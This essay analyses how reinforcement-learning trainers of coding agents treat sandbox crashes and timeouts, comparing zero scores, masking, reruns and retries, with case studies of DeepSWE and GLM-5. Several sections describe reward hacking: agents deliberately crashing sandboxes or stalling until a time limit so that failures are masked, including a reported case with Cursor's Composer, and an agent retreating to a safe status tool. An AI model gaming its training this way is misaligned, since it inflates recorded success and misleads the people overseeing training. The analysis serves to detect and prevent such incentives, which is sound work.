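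Experimenters are familiar with the same error. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that researchers distort their estimates when they condition on a variable that the treatment could have affected. For example, a drug trial that left out every patient who quit because of side effects would make the drug look better than it is.

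It also matters whether the trainer deletes only the interrupted step or the whole episode. In Armstrong's example, the move from $s_1$ to $s_3$ comes before the interruption. A method that learns from single transitions, such as Q-learning, can keep that move and drop only the interrupted step, so its value for $a$ still reflects that $a$ often leads to $s_3$. This is why El Mhamdi and colleagues could prove that removing interrupted observations leaves the other transition probabilities intact. Plain GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole episode, and when the trainer deletes the episode, it also loses the evidence about the earlier choice.

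If the faults are part of the task, the bias is simple to correct. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies simulated robots whose episodes end when they fail, and finds that a method that learns only from the futures that occurred systematically overestimates its chances. The correction weights the estimate by the probability of surviving. In Armstrong's example, multiplying the 2/3 seen among the remaining episodes by the 1/2 chance of remaining gives the true 1/3.

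Trainers sometimes delete episodes in which nothing went wrong. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained an agent on command-line tasks. To keep a few slow attempts from holding up each update, their scheduler launches 560 attempts for a batch of 512, keeps the first 512 to finish and cancels the others. In one step it cancelled 48 of 561 attempts, although the batch counted as full. The time an attempt takes depends on the task and on the agent's behaviour, and the hardest kinds of task were over-represented among the cancelled attempts. This can bias training against good behaviour, because thorough attempts that need more time are cancelled along with stuck ones.

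### Heavy and light testing

The next example uses invented numbers. A coding agent can check its work in two ways. Heavy testing runs the full test suite. It ends in a fault 40% of the time, and 80% of the runs without a fault succeed. Light testing runs a few quick tests, never causes a fault and succeeds 60% of the time.

If the trainer scores faulted episodes as zero, heavy testing earns an average of $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ against 0.60 for light testing, so the agent learns to test lightly. If the trainer masks those episodes, or reruns them until they finish cleanly, heavy testing averages 0.80 against 0.60 for light testing, so the agent learns to test heavily.

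Scoring ranks heavy and light testing correctly if users will meet the same faults and lose their work to them, while masking does so if the faults come from the training cluster and users will never see them. Between these cases, the correct order depends on the fault rate in deployment, $f$. Heavy testing succeeds for users in $0.8(1-f)$ of cases, which is better than light testing as long as $f$ is below 25%. A trainer whose cluster faults 40% of the time and whose users see faults 10% of the time should therefore prefer the masked comparison, although heavy testing's true success rate for users is 0.72, compared with 0.80 under masking and 0.48 under scoring.

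Masking also gives a reliable comparison only if the clean runs are typical of the faulted ones. Large projects have large test suites, so memory faults may hit mostly the hard tasks. Suppose the faulted heavy runs would have succeeded only 20% of the time on a perfect machine. Heavy testing would then succeed in $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$ of cases without any faults, which is worse than light testing. The same is true whenever the faulted heavy runs would have succeeded less than 30% of the time. The masked comparison would then be wrong even for users who never meet a fault.

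The rules give more similar results as faults become rarer. At a fault rate of 1%, heavy testing is worth 0.79 under scoring and 0.80 under masking, and it is the better option under both. When the options are closer together, fewer faults are needed to reverse their order. If heavy testing succeeded in 62% of clean runs, a fault rate just above 3% would be enough. Repairing the machines may therefore help more than refining the rule. The KwaiKAT Team, whose sandboxes often failed early in training, reports in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* that tuning only the learning algorithm's settings did not improve the reward curve.

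### Reruns, retries and what they leave behind

Masking and rerunning share a bias because both judge an option only by its clean runs. They differ in how many episodes of each kind reach the optimiser. Suppose that the agent chooses heavy testing half the time and starts 100 episodes:

| Rule | Heavy episodes trained on | Light episodes trained on | Average rewards compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score faults as zero | 50 | 50 | 0.48 and 0.60 |
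| Mask faulted episodes | 30 | 50 | 0.80 and 0.60 |
| Rerun, and let the agent choose again | 37.5 | 62.5 | 0.80 and 0.60 |
| Rerun with the same kind of testing | 50 | 50 | 0.80 and 0.60 |

If the agent chooses again between heavy and light testing in each rerun, the mix of heavy and light episodes is the same as under masking, and the rerun only fills the batch. If the rerun starts from a state saved after the choice, heavy testing regains its full weight. Reruns also restore the balance between tasks. Under masking, a task on which 40% of attempts fault contributes 60 episodes for every 100 from a task without faults, so the agent trains less on the projects that strain the machines most.

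This loss grows quickly when a single failure discards the whole episode. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) considers a grader that runs $n$ tests, each with probability $f$ of failing for infrastructure reasons. Discarding every episode with at least one such failure removes a fraction $1-(1-f)^n$ of the episodes. With 80 tests and a failure rate of 2%, that is about 80%, and the remaining episodes come disproportionately from tasks with few tests.

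Getting one clean heavy episode takes $1/0.6$, or about 1.7, attempts on average, but the reward is the same as if the first attempt had worked. Training with reruns therefore gives the agent no incentive to put less load on the machines.

Retrying only the failed call, rather than rerunning the episode, keeps the agent's earlier choices in the data, so a successful retry deletes nothing. It also helps separate machine faults from those the agent caused. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten episodes fault because of the machines and ten because of what the agent ran. If a machine fault recurs in one retry out of ten and an agent-caused fault in nine out of ten, retrying each failed call once leaves ten faults, nine of them caused by the agent. Scoring those ten episodes as zero would then mostly penalise faults the agent caused, and masking them would mostly excuse the agent.

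The separation works only if machine faults are brief. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, a sandbox that shared its machine with the training job failed to complete 294 of 724 timing jobs without added load, and 613 when other programs demanded twice the machine's processor capacity. Retrying on the same overloaded machine cannot fix these failures, so some faults that remain after retries will still come from the operator's machine.

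How a system handles the last failed retry therefore matters as much as retrying. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains one model to write code and another to write tests, makes up to five attempts, a minute apart, and gives a reward of zero if they all fail. The stated reason is that all samples in a group will share the same reward, so their advantage will be zero. This is true when the whole sandbox service is down, but if the service fails for one sample in a group and the others succeed, that sample gets a negative advantage, as it would for an ordinary failure.

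Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FC-SWE*, use second attempts for another purpose, to teach a coding agent to recover after its patch fails the tests. They keep the failed attempt in training with its own reward of zero, because dropping it would remove the behaviour the successful attempt is meant to contrast with. A second attempt exists only if the first one failed, so the outcomes determine which episodes the baseline averages over. Liufu and colleagues acknowledge that their update is therefore no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. A trainer who fills a group with reruns loses the same guarantee.

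### An agent that causes a fault on purpose

In the cases so far, the agent ran into faults while trying to do the task. An agent might also learn to cause a fault to escape a bad score, as Cursor's coding model Composer did during training. Whether training encourages this depends on the baseline, and a second example with invented numbers quantifies the effect.

An agent facing a hard task makes a real attempt with probability 0.8 and succeeds in a quarter of these attempts. With probability 0.2 it deliberately causes a fault. The model chooses between the two options by a softmax, which turns a score for each option, called a logit, into a probability:

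$$\pi_F = \frac{e^{z_F}}{e^{z_F}+e^{z_A}}$$

Here $z_F$ is the logit of the fault and $z_A$ that of the attempt. If training raises $z_F$, deliberate faults become more frequent. The policy gradient needs the slope of each option's log-probability with respect to $z_F$. For the fault itself the slope is $1-\pi_F = 0.8$. For the attempt it is $-\pi_F = -0.2$, because a more likely attempt leaves less probability for the fault. Weighting each slope by how often the option occurs and by its average advantage, $A_F$ or $A_A$, gives the expected gradient:

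$$g = 0.2 \times 0.8 \times A_F - 0.8 \times 0.2 \times A_A = 0.16\,(A_F - A_A)$$

Masking the faulted episodes sets $A_F$ to zero because they then produce no gradient. The four designs below differ only in these two advantages. All four use a large group of attempts and do not divide by the standard deviation.

| Design | Baseline | $A_F$ | $A_A$ | Gradient on the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the fault as zero | 0.20, the mean of all episodes | −0.20 | +0.05 | −0.04 |
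| Mask after computing the group baseline | 0.20, with faults counted as zero | 0 | +0.05 | −0.008 |
| Mask before computing the group baseline | 0.25, the mean of real attempts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask under a fixed baseline shared by all tasks | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.04 |

Scoring discourages the deliberate fault. Masking after the baseline is computed also discourages it, but only a fifth as strongly, while masking before the baseline is computed neither encourages nor discourages it. Under the shared baseline, masking encourages the fault as strongly as scoring discourages it.

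The last result occurs even though the trainer never gives the fault a reward. The agent succeeds at the hard task a quarter of the time, which is below a baseline set for easier tasks, so training makes real attempts less likely. In a softmax, lowering their probability raises the fault's. Masking therefore has the same effect as giving the fault a reward equal to the baseline. It makes the fault more likely on tasks where the agent's average reward from real attempts is below the baseline, and less likely where that average is above it. With the same baseline of 0.5 and a success rate of 75%, the gradient would be −0.04.

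Without masking, the choice of baseline would not affect the average update, because the slopes, weighted by how often each option occurs, sum to zero: $0.2 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0$. Masking removes one of the two terms, so the baseline no longer cancels. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* shows a closely related result for importance weights, which correct for differences between the model that produced the text and the model in training. Once developers truncate or mask those weights, adding a constant to every reward generally changes the gradient.

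Each attempt's own reward is part of the group mean, which multiplies the gradient by $(n-1)/n$, so with eight attempts −0.04 becomes −0.035. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the gradient larger without changing its sign in this example, but it also changes each task's share of the total gradient. In simulations with 6,000 simple policies of this kind, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that tasks with success rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17.0% of the total gradient in GRPO, compared with 14.3% in a variant that does not divide. An occasional fault on a task the model almost always fails therefore carries somewhat more weight in standard GRPO.

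### Before or after the baseline

The order of two steps in the training code thus decides whether a masked fault is slightly discouraged or ignored. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) derives the general result that, if masked responses count as zeros in the baseline, the remaining responses have an average advantage equal to the masked share times their mean reward. In the example that is $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, the figure in the table. This leftover advantage makes the agent's remaining behaviour more likely, whether or not it was better than usual.

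Several training recipes avoid this by removing masked episodes before computing advantages. *ClawGym II* excludes episodes with explicit sandbox failures, such as connection errors and failed start-ups, from both the advantages and the loss. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) also excludes removed samples from both, and drops any group with at most one sample left, since a single result has nothing to be compared with.

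Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *iCoder-27B*, give the fullest account of why. They used an AI agent to run most of the development of a model that designs circuits and writes code for graphics processors. A compiler crash or a lost request could leave a response without a verdict. Scoring all such cases as zero penalised whole families of tasks and made a broken grader look like a weakness of the model. Their trainer now retries failures that appear on a fixed list of system errors. If there is still no verdict, it labels the response with a reward of −1, which is outside the normal range, and leaves the response out of the mean, the standard deviation and the count by which it divides the loss.

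They also considered giving unjudged responses the group's mean reward. This preserves the mean but makes the group look more uniform than it is. If two judged responses receive 1 and 0, their advantages are +1 and −1. Adding two unjudged responses at 0.5 shrinks the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.35, so the advantages grow to +1.41 and −1.41 without any new information about the judged responses.

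This design is safe only if the list of system errors is narrow. Simulation timeouts can leave a response without a verdict, and a badly designed circuit could plausibly cause a timeout. Yang, Lyu and colleagues treat any failure not on the list as the model's own, and under their rules the training run stops if too many responses have no verdict.

Standard software leaves these decisions to its users. NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo*, part of a training library, has one function that sets the loss of flagged samples to zero and another that overwrites the advantages of flagged messages with penalties. Setting the loss to zero does not by itself remove a sample's reward from the baseline. A developer can also share a baseline across tasks by accident. An introductory code example in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* subtracts the average reward of the entire batch, which may mix easy and hard tasks.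 This is harmless while every episode stays in the loss, but later adding a mask for faults would reward faults on the hard tasks. A PPO critic poses a similar risk if it overestimates the agent's chances on a task.

### When the agent can tell that it is failing

Masking before the baseline looked neutral because the agent chose between an attempt and a fault at the start, before it knew how the attempt would go. An agent that works for many turns usually learns something about how the attempt is going. After forty turns and a dozen failing tests, it may well be able to tell that it will not solve the task.

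Suppose that a quarter of attempts succeed and the rest reach a point where success is impossible. At that point the agent crashes the sandbox with probability 0.2 and otherwise submits a useless patch. If the trainer masks crashes before computing the baseline, 25 successes and 60 failures remain out of every 100 attempts, and the baseline is about 0.29. Submitting has an advantage of −0.29 and crashing has none, so the gradient on the crash, each time the agent reaches this point, is $0.16 \times 0.29 \approx +0.047$. Masking after computing the baseline gives +0.04, so both forms of masking now reward fault seeking.

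The reason is visible in the quantity that training raises. Let $C$ be the probability that an episode has no fault, and $N$ the probability that it has no fault and also succeeds. In a large group, masking before the baseline moves the model in the direction that increases

$$\frac{N}{C}$$

which is the success rate among clean episodes. An agent can increase this ratio by solving more tasks, or by making failures disappear from the denominator. Gholipour and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, draw the same distinction for methods that cut episodes short or filter them: an update can be correct for an altered objective without being correct for the original one.

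If crashed episodes are masked, an agent that solves a quarter of its tasks and crashes the sandbox whenever it is about to fail would have a recorded success rate of 100%. Training rewards would rise steadily as it learned to do this, even though it solved no more tasks than before. A trainer who masks faults should therefore track the share of masked episodes alongside the success rate, and compare that share on easy and hard tasks, because random machine faults should not depend closely on how likely the agent is to succeed.

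Scoring crashes as zero removes the incentive to crash but does not discourage crashing. An agent that cannot solve the task earns zero whether it submits or crashes, so the gradient at that point is zero. Only a reward below that of an ordinary failure discourages crashing. With a penalty of −0.5, the gradient is −0.08.

In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze argues against masking in general, with over-long answers as the main case. Leaving out episodes that could have happened in deployment biases the baseline, so kalomaze would rather cut over-long answers off and count them as failures. The argument is sound for the agent's own behaviour, but weaker for a network switch that fails in the training cluster, since that outcome could not have happened in deployment.

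### The price of scoring

Scoring crashed episodes keeps the agent from avoiding a bad score by crashing, but a penalty large enough to deter deliberate crashes also deters useful work that sometimes crashes. In the testing example, a penalty of −0.5 per fault would lower the value of heavy testing from 0.48 to $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.28$.

*Learning to Present* (2026) documents such a retreat. In a GRPO run of 1,000 steps, an agent for making slide presentations settled on a tool that only reports the current status. Calling it was safe and earned a small total reward of 0.35, while the tools that do the work could fail and earn negative rewards. The average reward rose from about −1.0 toward 0, which looked like progress. The run shows that an agent can improve its score by giving up actions that might fail, but not how much of the collapse came from the risk of failure and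 how much from the reward for checking the status. The failures in this run were also not sandbox faults.

Such caution may spread beyond the situations where it was learned. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) analyses agents that try actions not allowed in the current state. Training makes those actions less likely in that state, but also in states where they are allowed, because the network uses the same features for many states. If a language model behaves similarly, penalising it when a full test suite exhausts memory in one project could discourage it from running the full suite in projects where it works.

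Penalties do less damage when they apply only to the faulty step. Liufu and colleagues replace the advantage of any message that contains an invalid tool call with −5 and leave the advantage of the rest of the episode unchanged. This penalty is heavy compared with their ordinary advantages. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, their formula gives it +1 and each failed attempt about −0.38. The penalty suits malformed calls, which are nearly always the agent's fault, but it would be too harsh if a faulty parser had truncated the call.

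A penalty on individual steps can also correct a problem that the final reward doesn't show. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) trains a model to control a simulated robot by writing code. Some episodes succeeded after repeated runtime errors, so their advantages were positive and training reinforced the code that had produced the errors. The overall success rate kept rising from round 21 to round 26 while runtime errors came to dominate the failures, and the problem was visible only in a log of failures by category. It lasted for more than ten rounds before a deduction of 0.05 for each failed piece of code counteracted it. Recoverable errors thus need a penalty, but one small enough that the agent still keeps trying rather than giving up.

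The table sets each rule against both kinds of unwanted learning. "Hopeless" means that the agent can tell it will fail if it continues.

| Rule | Fault avoidance | Fault seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Score every fault as zero | Teaches it, more strongly where faults are common | Discourages it while an attempt has a chance; neutral when hopeless |
| Score every fault below an ordinary failure | Teaches it more strongly, even for external faults | Discourages it, including when hopeless |
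| Mask after the group baseline | Penalises faults less than scoring does; can favour fault-prone work | Discourages it slightly at the outset; rewards it when hopeless |
| Mask before the group baseline | Judges each option by its clean runs alone; can favour fault-prone work | Neutral at the outset; rewards it when hopeless |
| Mask under a baseline shared across tasks | Depends on how high the baseline is | Rewards it on every task where the agent expects to fall below the baseline |
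| Rerun whole episodes until they are clean | The same bias as masking before the baseline, with a full batch | Rewards it when hopeless, since a crash brings a new attempt |
| Retry the failed call, then score what remains as zero | Mostly limited to faults that persist | As for scoring, if the deliberate fault survives the retry |
| Mask external faults and score agent-caused ones | Limited to faults the agent can prevent, if the recorded causes are right | Discourages it unless the agent can make its own fault look external |

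## How DeepSWE masks episodes that time out

In July 2025, the Agentica research team and the cloud company Together AI released DeepSWE, a coding agent, along with its data, training code and logs. It is an early and well-documented case of masking in multi-turn training. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports that the team trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone on about 4,500 tasks from real software projects. Training ran for six days on 64 H100 graphics processors. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, rose from 23% to 42% in 200 steps.

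The agent has tools to run shell commands, search, edit files and submit its work, which ends the episode. In each iteration it attempted 64 tasks eight times each, which required 512 containers at once. With other experiments running in parallel, the team had thousands of containers open at a time. This overloaded Docker and crashed its daemon, the background program that starts and stops containers. The team then moved to Kubernetes, which spreads containers over many machines, and stored the disk images on each machine in advance.

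### Two kinds of timeout

Together AI calls its rule for unfinished episodes compact filtering. The rule masks any episode that fills the model's context window (the most text the model can process at once), uses up its allowed steps, or runs longer than 20 minutes. The time limit applies whether the delay comes from the model generating text or the environment executing commands.

An agent reaches the step limit through its own choices. The same is mostly true of the context limit, although a tool that prints a very long log also fills the context. But an episode can reach the 20-minute time limit because the agent ran a slow test suite, the model wrote too much at each step, or hundreds of other containers were competing for the same machines. Only the last of these is an external fault, but the rule masks the episode in all three cases. Together AI does not mention crashes in its description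 of the rule. An episode whose container died with the Docker daemon may have hung until the time limit, and the rule would then have masked it too.

After the agent submits, the grader runs a sample of the project's tests and gives a reward of 1 if the patch passes them within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. A timeout during testing therefore counts as a failure, even though training ignores episodes in which the agent runs out of time. The official SWE-bench evaluation allows 30 minutes for the tests, but Together AI shortened the limit to speed up training.

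The difference can be large for a single attempt. DeepSWE's baseline for each attempt is the mean reward of the other attempts at the same task. Suppose two of the other seven attempts succeed, and the eighth produces a correct patch but gets zero reward because its tests need six minutes, which is over the limit. Its advantage is $0 - 2/7 \approx -0.29$, so training discourages a correct solution. With a longer test limit, the advantage would have been +0.71. If the agent had instead run past 20 minutes before submitting, the attempt would have produced no gradient.

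Scoring slow tests as zero is defensible, since a patch can make a program slow or cause it to hang. The rule does little harm on projects whose tests always take longer than five minutes, because all eight attempts score zero and none has an advantage. It does more harm on projects whose tests take about five minutes, where the load on the grading machine may determine which correct patches pass.

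### The two reasons and the evidence for them

Together AI's first reason for compact filtering is that an agent can pass the tests by accident. It may write a correct patch in its first ten steps without noticing, then edit unrelated files until it hits a limit. If the episode earns a reward, training reinforces the pointless edits along with the correct patch, and the reward may collapse once enough of these habits build up. Under compact filtering, only a deliberate submission can earn a reward, which should encourage the agent to test its patch first.

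Faults are usually masked so that the agent isn't penalized for failures it didn't cause, but this argument is about undeserved successes. It is a good reason to withhold the reward of 1, but scoring every unsubmitted episode as zero would also do that. Together AI doesn't mention slow machines in either of its reasons, although they are the best case for masking a timeout.

The evidence for the first reason is an ablation that compares training with and without compact filtering on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Together AI reports that filtering prevented or delayed the collapse of the reward. This supports the filter as a whole, at least for the smaller model. But all three masks were on in one run and off in the other, so the ablation can't show whether masking timeouts helped. If Together AI's explanation of the collapse is right, unfinished episodes in the unfiltered run could also earn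 a reward of 1. The ablation would then compare masking with rewarding accidental successes, and wouldn't show whether masking is better than scoring unfinished episodes as zero.

The second reason is that filtering reduces excessive thinking at each step and encourages the agent to reason over more steps. The evidence is one training run with filtering, in which the average response became shorter and the average number of steps rose. Without a matching unfiltered run, this does not establish that filtering caused either change.

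Another, less favourable explanation for the rise in steps is that masking gives an agent that expects its patch to fail a reason to keep working until it hits a limit. DeepSWE clearly learned more than this, because its validation score rose, and that score counts only submitted patches that pass all tests. But it may also have learned to keep going until the limit on tasks it could not solve. Comparing the share of masked episodes on easy and hard tasks would help to show whether it did.

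### The origin in mathematics

Compact filtering extends overlong filtering, a technique that ByteDance and its academic partners introduced in *DAPO* (2025). They trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems in a single answer, without tools, and cut off any answer longer than 20,480 tokens. By default, the trainer penalised these truncated answers. The team argued that this could penalise sound reasoning merely for its length, so they removed truncated answers from the loss. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, adding the filter to plain GRPO raised the score from 30% to 36%, or about two more correct answers.

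The team also introduced a length penalty that grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so a correct answer with 18,432 tokens receives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Adding this penalty after two other changes raised the score from 38 to 41, and the complete method reached 50. These figures suggest that the final method used both the mask and the penalty. But according to the documentation of verl, the library DAPO runs on, as quoted by the blogger kalomaze, most of the experiments, including the best one, did not use the mask because it was "somehow overlapping" with the penalty. DeepSWE adopted the mask, and Together AI's list of training techniques contains no length penalty.

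In DAPO's mathematics setting, the model alone determines how long its answer is, so truncation is never an external fault. The argument for masking truncated answers there depends on the length limit being arbitrary. An agent with tools can also run out of time because a machine is slow, so masking is better justified for DeepSWE's timeouts than for DAPO's truncated answers.

### Masking as the absence of pressure

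In kalomaze's view, the verl documentation misses how much masking differs from a length penalty. A length penalty makes long answers less rewarding than short ones, so training favours answers that finish in time. Masking provides no such incentive, and kalomaze calls it "the absence of pressure." Users therefore still receive the runaway answers that training ignored. Hard problems also tend to need longer reasoning, so masking long answers removes more of the evidence about hard problems than about easy ones.

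The main example is Open-R1, Hugging Face's public project to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In April 2025 the project trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, and lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, logged the results. Under plain GRPO, the answers grew uncontrollably long midway through training. Training was unstable when the trainer used each batch for four updates instead of one, but masking unfinished answers made it mostly stable.

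The model still produced runaway answers with the mask in place. Given a puzzle about dwarves and teacups, it began with ordinary reasoning and then produced a long string of unrelated words. This is consistent with kalomaze's argument, since the mask provided no training signal to stop.

A few days later, lewtun called the mask essential to stability but reported a new issue. In a run that used the mask and trained on about 20,000 problems, rewards rose, but scores on the mathematics tests AIME and MATH-500 improved and then declined. The team suspected that the training problems were too easy or too different from the test problems. Removing the easier problems reduced the decline, and with the problem set from DAPO, rewards and test scores rose together. These results suggest that the data was at least part of the cause. The mask was probably still on in those later runs, though lewtun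 does not say so. If it was, the results also count against blaming the mask.

kalomaze also quotes a later explanation from the project, that the collapse disappeared when the team raised the number of problems per batch from 32 to 128. The published curves do not seem to kalomaze to fit this. On one dataset, a run with 64 problems per batch had not collapsed, while a run with 128 appeared to be on its way to collapse. Still, kalomaze admits that there are too many confounding variables to prove that the mask was responsible. The missing experiment is a comparison of test scores between two runs that differ only in the mask. Open-R1 is therefore a good reason to check a masked run against outside tests, and weak evidence that masking causes the decline.

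### The reply available to DeepSWE

Together AI could answer that its 20-minute limit exists to keep training moving, and that users would not encounter timeouts caused by an overloaded cluster. Scoring such timeouts as zero would teach the agent to avoid slow but useful commands, such as a full test run. Masking them puts no pressure on the agent to avoid timeouts, which is what a trainer wants when the agent did nothing wrong.

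Even with masking, training still favours finishing on any task where the agent has a fair chance of success, because the agent gets a positive advantage only by submitting a patch that passes. This incentive disappears when the agent can predict that it will fail, and kalomaze's objection is hard to answer in that case.

The reply is weaker for the step and context limits. Together AI evaluated DeepSWE with at most 100 steps and about 64,000 tokens of context, and an agent that reaches either limit before finishing has failed. Masking episodes that reach the context limit would be easier to defend if the limit was lower in training than in evaluation, because some of those episodes could then have succeeded with more room. The documentation of rLLM, the library that the team used to train DeepSWE, gives conflicting figures for the training limit. Its *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example*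 labels the training script with a context of 16,000 tokens, while a longer guide lists 65,536.

### Penalising long episodes instead

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, raise an objection similar to kalomaze's about coding agents, and name DeepSWE as an example of the practice. In their training, the agent was often stuck in a loop in episodes that exceeded the context limit. Discarding those episodes removes the examples that would teach the agent not to loop, so looping may become more frequent. They present this as an observation and do not compare runs with and without the mask.

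Their own recipe keeps long episodes and reduces their reward. The agent makes ten attempts at each task and may take up to $T_{\max}$ turns, which is 40 in the first stage of training and 80 in the second. From the tenth turn on, an episode of $|\tau|$ turns receives an additional reward of

$$R_{\text{length}} = \frac{10 - |\tau|}{T_{\max} - 10}$$

In the second stage, a correct patch after 45 turns earns $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. A correct patch after 80 turns earns 0, the same as a wrong patch submitted within ten turns. An episode that reaches 80 turns without a solution gets −1, so an agent that sees no way forward should stop early, whereas compact filtering gives it a reason to continue.

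This penalty counts turns instead of minutes, so a slow machine does not increase it. But it treats loops and careful testing alike, so it discourages both.

The average number of steps in Golubev and colleagues' runs grew significantly in the second stage, as did the number of episodes that ended in a submission. Both may have grown because the team had doubled the turn limit and made the tasks harder. DeepSWE's episodes might also have become longer even without compact filtering.

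The final scores do not show which rule is better. Golubev and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 11% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, close to DeepSWE's 42%, but they used a different model and different tasks, and first trained the model on its own successful episodes. Before training, they also ran each task's tests 50 times and dropped the tasks whose results varied, which removed one source of wrong rewards.

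### Truncation and termination

Instead of masking or penalizing timeouts, Pardo and colleagues credit the agent with an estimate of the rewards it could still have earned. The agent gets this credit only when the trainer stops an episode although the task could have continued, which researchers now call truncation. They call it termination when the task itself ends, for instance because the agent has submitted a patch.

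A coding agent like DeepSWE gets no reward until the grader runs, so all the credit for a truncated episode would come from this estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that the average reward on a task is 0.25. An agent that runs out of time with a nearly finished patch and a 60% chance of success would get an advantage of $0.60 - 0.25 = +0.35$. An agent stuck in a loop, with a 2% chance of success, would get −0.23. Training would discourage the loop without punishing good work on a slow machine, whereas masking treats both episodes the same way.

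GRPO, however, has no value function to supply the estimate. The group's mean reward is no substitute, because it measures the chance of success from the start of the task, not from the point where the trainer stopped the episode. Giving a truncated attempt the mean reward of the other attempts would make its advantage zero, which has the same effect on that attempt as masking it. A trainer could instead save the sandbox, let the agent finish several times from where it was stopped, and average the results, but this would use up much of the time that the limit was supposed to save.

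Pardo and colleagues' distinction also suggests that DeepSWE's three limits need different rules. The step limit also applies in evaluation, so it is part of the task, as is the context limit if it is the same in training and evaluation. The agent should be able to see how many steps and tokens remain, and an episode that exceeds either limit should count as a failure. The 20-minute limit exists only to keep training moving, so an episode that reaches it is truncated.

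Showing the agent how much time remains would help even without a critic. In one of Pardo and colleagues' experiments, an agent had three moves to reach one of two goals on a small grid. When it could not see how many moves were left, Q-learning always sent it toward the nearest goal, even if it had too few moves to get there. This happened because Q-learning builds its estimates on other estimates, so the value of a goal spread to cells from which the agent could no longer reach it in time. REINFORCE avoids this error because it learns from the complete rewards of finished episodes, as GRPO does. But Pardo and colleagues point out that such methods still cannot learn the best behaviour in many tasks if the agent does not know how much time is left.

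### What rLLM masks now

rLLM still offers compact filtering, but the filter is no longer on by default in the settings documented as of July 2026. When a developer turns it on, it masks timeouts and errors unless the developer changes those options. The example configuration in rLLM's April 2026 training guide turns the filter on and masks both.

| How the episode ended | DeepSWE, July 2025 | rLLM in 2026, with the filter switched on |
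|---|---|---|
| Context or length limit | Masked | Masked |
| Step limit | Masked | Masked |
| Timeout during the episode | Masked after 20 minutes | Masked; the developer sets the limit |
| Error | Not mentioned | Masked |
| Unknown reason | Not mentioned | Kept in training |

rLLM's option to mask errors goes beyond the rule that Together AI described in 2025. It depends on how an episode ended, not on who caused the error, so an agent that crashes its own sandbox can avoid a penalty. The GLM-5 recipe instead excludes failures according to their recorded cause. In rLLM, an episode that ends for an unknown reason stays in training with its reward, so an unrecognised fault can still count against the agent. One of rLLM's training modes also allows up to three retries after a failure, which should remove some brief faults before the filter applies.

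The stated purpose of the filter has also changed. In the longer guide to DeepSWE, rLLM presents it as a way to waste less computation. Masking can save at most the computation for the update, because the trainer detects a timeout only after the agent has used the full 20 minutes. The guide also lists the fraction of episodes that time out among the main quantities to monitor during training. If that fraction rises while the machines are working normally, the agent may be learning to let episodes time out.

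## How GLM-5 excludes crashed sandboxes and retries failed requests

DeepSWE's filter masks an episode according to how it ended. The recipe for GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, also considers why an episode failed. The GLM-5 Team (2026), in *GLM-5*, the February report of Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, described training on more than 10,000 software-engineering tasks, along with terminal and search tasks. Their system can run over 1,000 episodes at once, and some of the sandboxes crash for reasons unrelated to the model. The rule for these crashes has four steps:

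1. Record the reason for each failure.
2. Exclude the episodes that failed because the environment collapsed.
3. If more than half of the group's episodes are still valid, repeat some of them until the group is full again.
4. Otherwise, drop the whole group.

The GLM-5 team says it excludes these crashes because they reflect an unstable environment and not the model's ability, so counting them as failures would add noise. The team also says the procedure makes training more stable, but presents no ablation of it. Pu and colleagues and the KwaiKAT Team both saw training improve after they repaired their sandboxes, which supports the claim that crashes harm training. Their results don't show whether a trainer should exclude the remaining crashes, rerun them or score them.

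### Refilling a group from five valid episodes

On agent tasks, GLM-5's training uses an episode's reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose that three of eight sandboxes crash and the five valid episodes earn 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, for a mean of 0.40. The trainer now needs three repeats, and *GLM-5* does not specify how to pick them. If the trainer computes the mean after refilling the group, the choice changes every advantage:

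| Episodes repeated | Baseline | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (train on the five) | 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Three failures | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| One success, two failures | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Two successes, one failure | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| The same success three times | 0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 |

If the trainer picks three different episodes at random, the baseline averages 0.40 over the ten possible selections, so random repeats add noise without shifting the baseline on average. Choosing repeats in a fixed order could shift it. For example, if a program always repeated the episodes that finished first, on a task where successes take longer than failures, it would repeat mostly failures and set the baseline too low.

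A repeated episode also counts more than once in the update. When the trainer repeats one success three times, its four copies have a combined weight of $4 \times 0.375 = 1.5$, while the other success has a weight of 0.375. If the repeated patch passed the tests by luck, the refill gives that lucky pass more influence on the update.

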